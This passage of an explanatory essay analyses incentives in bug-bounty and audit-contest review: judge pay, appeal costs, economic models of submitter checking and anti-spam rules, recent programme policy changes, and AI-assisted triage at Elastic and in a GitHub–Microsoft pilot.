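| Volunteer maintainers | Usually unpaid | Safer software |
| Code4rena judges | A share of the pool | Indirect, through objections and future work |
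| CodeHawks community judges | Being in the top five | Mostly for judges near fifth place |
| Sherlock community judges | Agreement with other judges or an expert | Direct, if other judges also look |

None of these arrangements ties a reviewer's pay to a later patch or attack, and neither CodeHawks' nor Sherlock's terms mention planted findings.

Two of the three contest platforms have since dropped this model. Code4rena announced on 14 May 2026 that it would close, as BlockBeats' *Code4rena has announced its shutdown* reports. By October, Sherlock had replaced its contests with Audit Engine, a service in which the company itself manages judging. There is no sign that either platform dropped the model because of how it paid judges.

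### Appeals and who has a reason to make them

Contests have an advantage over most other kinds of review because somebody usually loses money when a judge makes a mistake. A researcher loses a prize if a judge rejects their valid report, and the other researchers receive smaller shares of the pool if a judge accepts an invalid one. Wrong rejections, which tend to go unnoticed elsewhere, are therefore more likely to be discovered.

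Platforms charge for appeals to discourage hopeless ones. Sherlock gave researchers 24 hours to appeal and charged 2 signal. Cantina, another contest platform, deducts $100 from a researcher's future winnings if an appeal fails. If a successful appeal would bring $1,000, appealing is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 9%. For $10,000, the threshold is about 1%. The deduction doesn't deter researchers who expect no future winnings. Cantina lets only the original submitter appeal, so rivals can't use this process to challenge a wrong acceptance.

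Sherlock has a more expensive procedure for disputes over bounties on software already in use. Its *Dispute Resolution* gives a committee a week to decide. Either side can then pay about $15,000, which only a large bounty would justify, to take the case to a token-weighted vote at the UMA oracle.

An AI system that scans code for the organiser loses nothing when a reviewer wrongly rejects its finding, so nobody appeals. The organiser could give someone a reason to appeal, for example by paying a second reviewer for each rejection they challenge that a trusted expert then overturns. In the 94% batch, 94 of a careful reviewer's 148 rejections are wrong, so the second reviewer would have many to challenge.

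### Making submitters check first

Organisers can also reduce reviewing by getting submitters to check their own reports. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags) explains why submitters have little reason to do so.

In their model, a submitter spends time *t* searching and finds *D* suspected flaws, of which a share *Φ* are valid. The submitter can then spend time *v* checking *I* of them. The submitter drops those that turn out to be invalid and reports the rest, so the organisation receives *ΦD* valid reports and (1 − *Φ*)(*D* − *I*) invalid ones. If the bounty is *b* and an hour of the submitter's time is worth *W*, the submitter earns

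*bΦD* − *W*(*t* + *v*).

Checking only reduces this amount, because the submitter loses nothing by sending the invalid reports that checking would remove. The submitter's best choice is therefore *v* = 0. Raising the bounty makes submitters search for longer but doesn't make them check anything.

Laszka and colleagues compare three remedies. An *accuracy threshold* admits only submitters with a high enough share of valid reports. A *rate limit* caps how many reports each person can send. Their own proposal, a *validation reward*, pays people for accuracy, and the version they analyse deducts a fine for every invalid report.

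In their main example, a fifth of suspected flaws are valid. A valid report is worth 10 to the organisation, and processing any report costs 1. Without a policy, the best bounty is 2.07. With the bounty fixed at 2.07, the table uses the model's formulas to show what happens to a programme that would otherwise receive 100 valid reports.

| Policy | Valid reports | Invalid reports | Increase in the organisation's net benefit |
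|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 400 | – |
| Accuracy threshold of 74% | 76 | 27 | 70% |
| Best rate limit | 66 | 4 | 55% |
| Validation reward large enough for full checking | 71 | 0 | 69% |

All three policies reduce the number of valid reports by a quarter to a third, because checking takes effort and makes searching less profitable. The organisation still gains because it has far fewer invalid reports to process. The rate limit is the riskiest choice, since setting it slightly too high or too low loses much of the benefit.

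The results change when the researchers add a second group of submitters who are worse at checking. The validation reward then improves the organisation's net benefit by 52%, compared with 31% for the accuracy threshold and 13% for the rate limit. A fine lets each group check as much as is worthwhile for it, while a threshold makes everyone meet the same standard. If the bounty is too low, none of the policies helps, and they may deter people from taking part.

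A sensible fine for an invalid finding is roughly the cost of processing a report. Suppose that cost is $100, as in the running example, and a submitter's check always exposes an invalid finding. In the batch where 50% of findings are valid, checking a finding saves the submitter an average of $50 in fines and saves the organiser the same amount in processing costs. In the batch where 94% are valid, it saves each of them only $6. When nearly all findings are valid, making submitters check every one wastes effort unless each check costs very little.

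HackerOne's early experience is consistent with the model. Laszka and colleagues report that 54% of its submissions were invalid before it introduced accuracy requirements and rate limits, and about 25% afterwards. The figures are HackerOne's own and predate 2017. False reports took much more effort to write then.

The model assumes that the organisation always learns whether a report is valid once it has paid to process it. If reviewers wrongly reject a tenth of valid reports, a submitter who sends only valid reports will appear 90% accurate and still pay fines. Even with rules for submitters, the organisation therefore still needs to give reviewers good incentives.

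### What programmes require now

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes many of the rules that programmes have introduced since 2023. The table adds recent changes at GitHub and Google.

| Date | Programme | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Sherlock | Withholds payouts from researchers with too few valid reports or too low a share of them |
| 2025 | Code4rena | Limits submissions more tightly for researchers with poor records |
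| October 2025 | Immunefi | Allows new researchers one report a day until one earns a bounty |
| February 2026 | Node.js, on HackerOne | Blocks new researchers who have no record of valid reports |
| March 2026 | Bugcrowd | Permanently bans people who mass-submit low-effort reports |
| March 2026 | Google's open-source bounty | Demands stronger proof |
| May 2026 | GitHub | Requires a working demonstration of each flaw |
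| 2026 | Cantina | Takes a deposit with each bounty report |
| July 2026 | GitHub | Cuts public bounties and creates an invitation-only tier |
| October 2026 | Google's open-source bounty | Stops taking reports of product vulnerabilities until 2027 |

Cantina's deposit resembles the validation reward, but the platform returns the money if it rejects a report made in good faith. The refund protects honest researchers from losing money over mistakes, including the reviewer's, but it also weakens their reason to check. Someone also has to judge whether the submitter acted in good faith, which may be harder than judging the finding.

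GitHub's May rule allowed AI-assisted reports as long as the submitter had reproduced the flaw. "What we need is the same standard we've always expected: validation," wrote Jarom Brown, one of its security engineers, as quoted in CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*. On 27 July, GitHub cut the public bounty for a critical flaw from $20,000–30,000 or more to a fixed $10,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers in the new invitation-only tier can still earn $30,000 or more for a critical flaw. GitHub (2026) also promises them faster responses and closer contact with its engineers. The tier combines an accuracy threshold with a higher bounty for those who pass it, which should help to keep skilled researchers.

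Demanding proof didn't stop invalid reports to Google's open-source programme, which pays between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. In March, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (CSO Online, 2026) reported that the company had started asking for better evidence, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service for open-source code. On 1 October, Google paused the programme because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google still accepts supply-chain reports and expects to announce a new format in the first quarter of 2027.

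Google still pays bounties elsewhere. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* describes a shift towards short reports that contain only a reproducer and anything else needed to confirm the flaw. Google expected to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

Requiring proof also gives the organiser a result it could use to score reviewers. But some real flaws are hard to demonstrate, and demonstrating others may be illegal. Oyama and colleagues mention leaked private keys that the security company GitGuardian reported. Reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof of exploitation, which would have required an actual attack.

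### When rules drive skilled researchers away

Oyama and colleagues' model, published in October 2026, shows how rules against spam can leave a company worse off. It builds on work by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. The company pays a bounty if a researcher wins and suffers a breach if an attacker does.

Deposits, paperwork and proof requirements all burden researchers but not attackers, who don't submit reports. Researchers leave until those who remain earn enough to make up for the extra burden, and attackers then find more vulnerabilities before researchers do. The company also has fewer reports to process, so the overall effect depends on how much processing costs.

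In the model, *β* is the cost of processing the reports that one unit of search effort generates. In the main example, the cost of taking part rises from 0.1285 to 0.1750 and the number of skilled researchers falls from 25.8 to 8.8, while the company's bounty stays at 20.46.

| Processing burden *β* | Company's cost before | Company's cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
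| 0.20 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.40 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.80 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

The two effects cancel out when *β* is about 0.211. The rules cost the company money below that threshold and save it money above. The threshold isn't a price per report, because the model doesn't separate the cost of processing a report from the number of reports.

The threshold rises with the cost of a breach, from 0.118 at a cost of 10 to 0.211 at 30, the cost in the main example, and 0.849 at 100. At a cost of 100, however, the rules drive away every skilled researcher. Companies that would lose the most from an attack therefore have the strongest reason to avoid these rules.

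A platform that tracks success per researcher may miss the harm. The remaining researchers have less competition and work harder, so each one's chance of being first to find a severe flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, even though the total amount of searching falls.

A larger bounty may not win back all the researchers a company loses. When *β* is 0.20, a company that always sets the best bounty raises it from 17.34 to 19.67, but the number of researchers still falls from 15.0 to 6.3. The company's costs rise from 14.56 to 14.99. In the main example, such a company never gains from the rules, because it could reduce the number of reports by lowering the bounty.

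These numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its size. The parameters come from a worked example in which attackers win most races to find a flaw, whereas in practice attackers exploit only a few per cent of published vulnerabilities. Changing the attackers' gains so that attackers find 5% to 50% of flaws first lowers the threshold to between 0.03 and 0.20. The race may also be less direct than the model assumes. Oyama and colleagues cite research in which two groups independently found the same flaw less than 1% of the time within 90 days, but about 40% of the time over 14 years.

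The model's biggest omission is spam. It assumes that every report comes from useful searching, so it doesn't count the benefit of stopping worthless reports, which is the rules' main purpose. Laszka and colleagues include invalid reports but no attackers. Each model therefore leaves out the main harm in the other, which helps to explain why Laszka and colleagues favour restrictions while this model gives reason to be wary of them.

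Oyama and colleagues offer a test that a company can partly apply with its own records. A rule has definitely helped if it saves more in processing and bounties than the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. For example, if a rule saves $200,000 a year and the company receives five fewer valid severe reports, the rule has helped as long as a breach costs less than $40,000. Above that, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may not find the flaws that researchers missed.

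A filter would save the same work without discouraging researchers if it removed only worthless reports. If it sometimes rejects valid reports too, it discourages researchers by lowering what they can expect to earn. A 10% chance of wrongful rejection takes $100 off the expected value of a $1,000 bounty, just as a $100 entry fee would.

### AI as the first reviewer

Elastic has built a filter of this kind. It received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. HackerOne's own AI screens them first, and Elastic's system then handles those that pass:

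1. Anthropic's model Claude assesses the report in eight stages, which include asking who could realistically carry out the attack and what access that person already has.
2. A second AI review forms its own view before it sees the first analysis, then looks for mistakes. If the two fundamentally disagree, the report goes straight to an engineer.
3. If the analysis recommends it, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on an isolated virtual machine.
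4. An engineer reads the results and makes the final decision.

A typical report costs about $2 to process. The system agreed with engineers' past decisions on 85% of 764 reports.

If the engineers were right 90% of the time and each report was simply valid or invalid, the system's 85% agreement with their past decisions could mean an accuracy anywhere from 75% to 95%. Its accuracy would be 75% if it disagreed with the engineers only when they were right, and 95% if it caught all their mistakes. The past decisions are probably least reliable for rejected reports, since wrong rejections seldom come to light.

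The agreement rate also depends on the mix of reports. Elastic's system rejects about 70% of reports at the analysis stage. If engineers had rejected the same share of the test reports, a program that rejected everything unread would have agreed with them 70% of the time. On a sample of 300 reports, the system's agreement with engineers rose from 75% to 84% after five rounds of changes. Engineers had accepted 68% of the reports that it recommended accepting, up from 52%, so nearly a third of those recommendations still contradicted the engineers' decisions.

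Elastic refined its rules on its full history of more than 3,300 reports, so the system may do less well on new ones. The company says performance on new reports is what matters and plans to publish it. But engineers now see the AI's analysis before they decide, which could lead them to agree with it more often without making either more accurate. Elastic could get a cleaner measure by having engineers judge a random share of reports without seeing the analysis.

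The second review is similarly limited because both reviews use Claude and may share mistakes. It still caught problems in about 15% of cases, including severity ratings that simply followed the submitter's claim. Reproducing a finding provides more independent evidence, and Elastic confirmed about half the findings it tried to reproduce.

In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft had people do the final check on AI-generated findings. A Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers verified the remaining findings by hand and suggested fixes, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

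The researchers spent an average of about two days on each project. That is roughly an hour for each report they sent if it means two days of one person's time, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked for two days. Either way, the companies paid for work that the projects would otherwise have had to do. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour.

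By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and released 14 of the fixes. A fix is good evidence that a report was right, and the maintainers were outside the group that checked the findings, so Microsoft could use fixes to assess its researchers' decisions to accept findings. The companies would have to re-examine a random sample of the thousands of findings that never reached a maintainer to estimate how many were real flaws.
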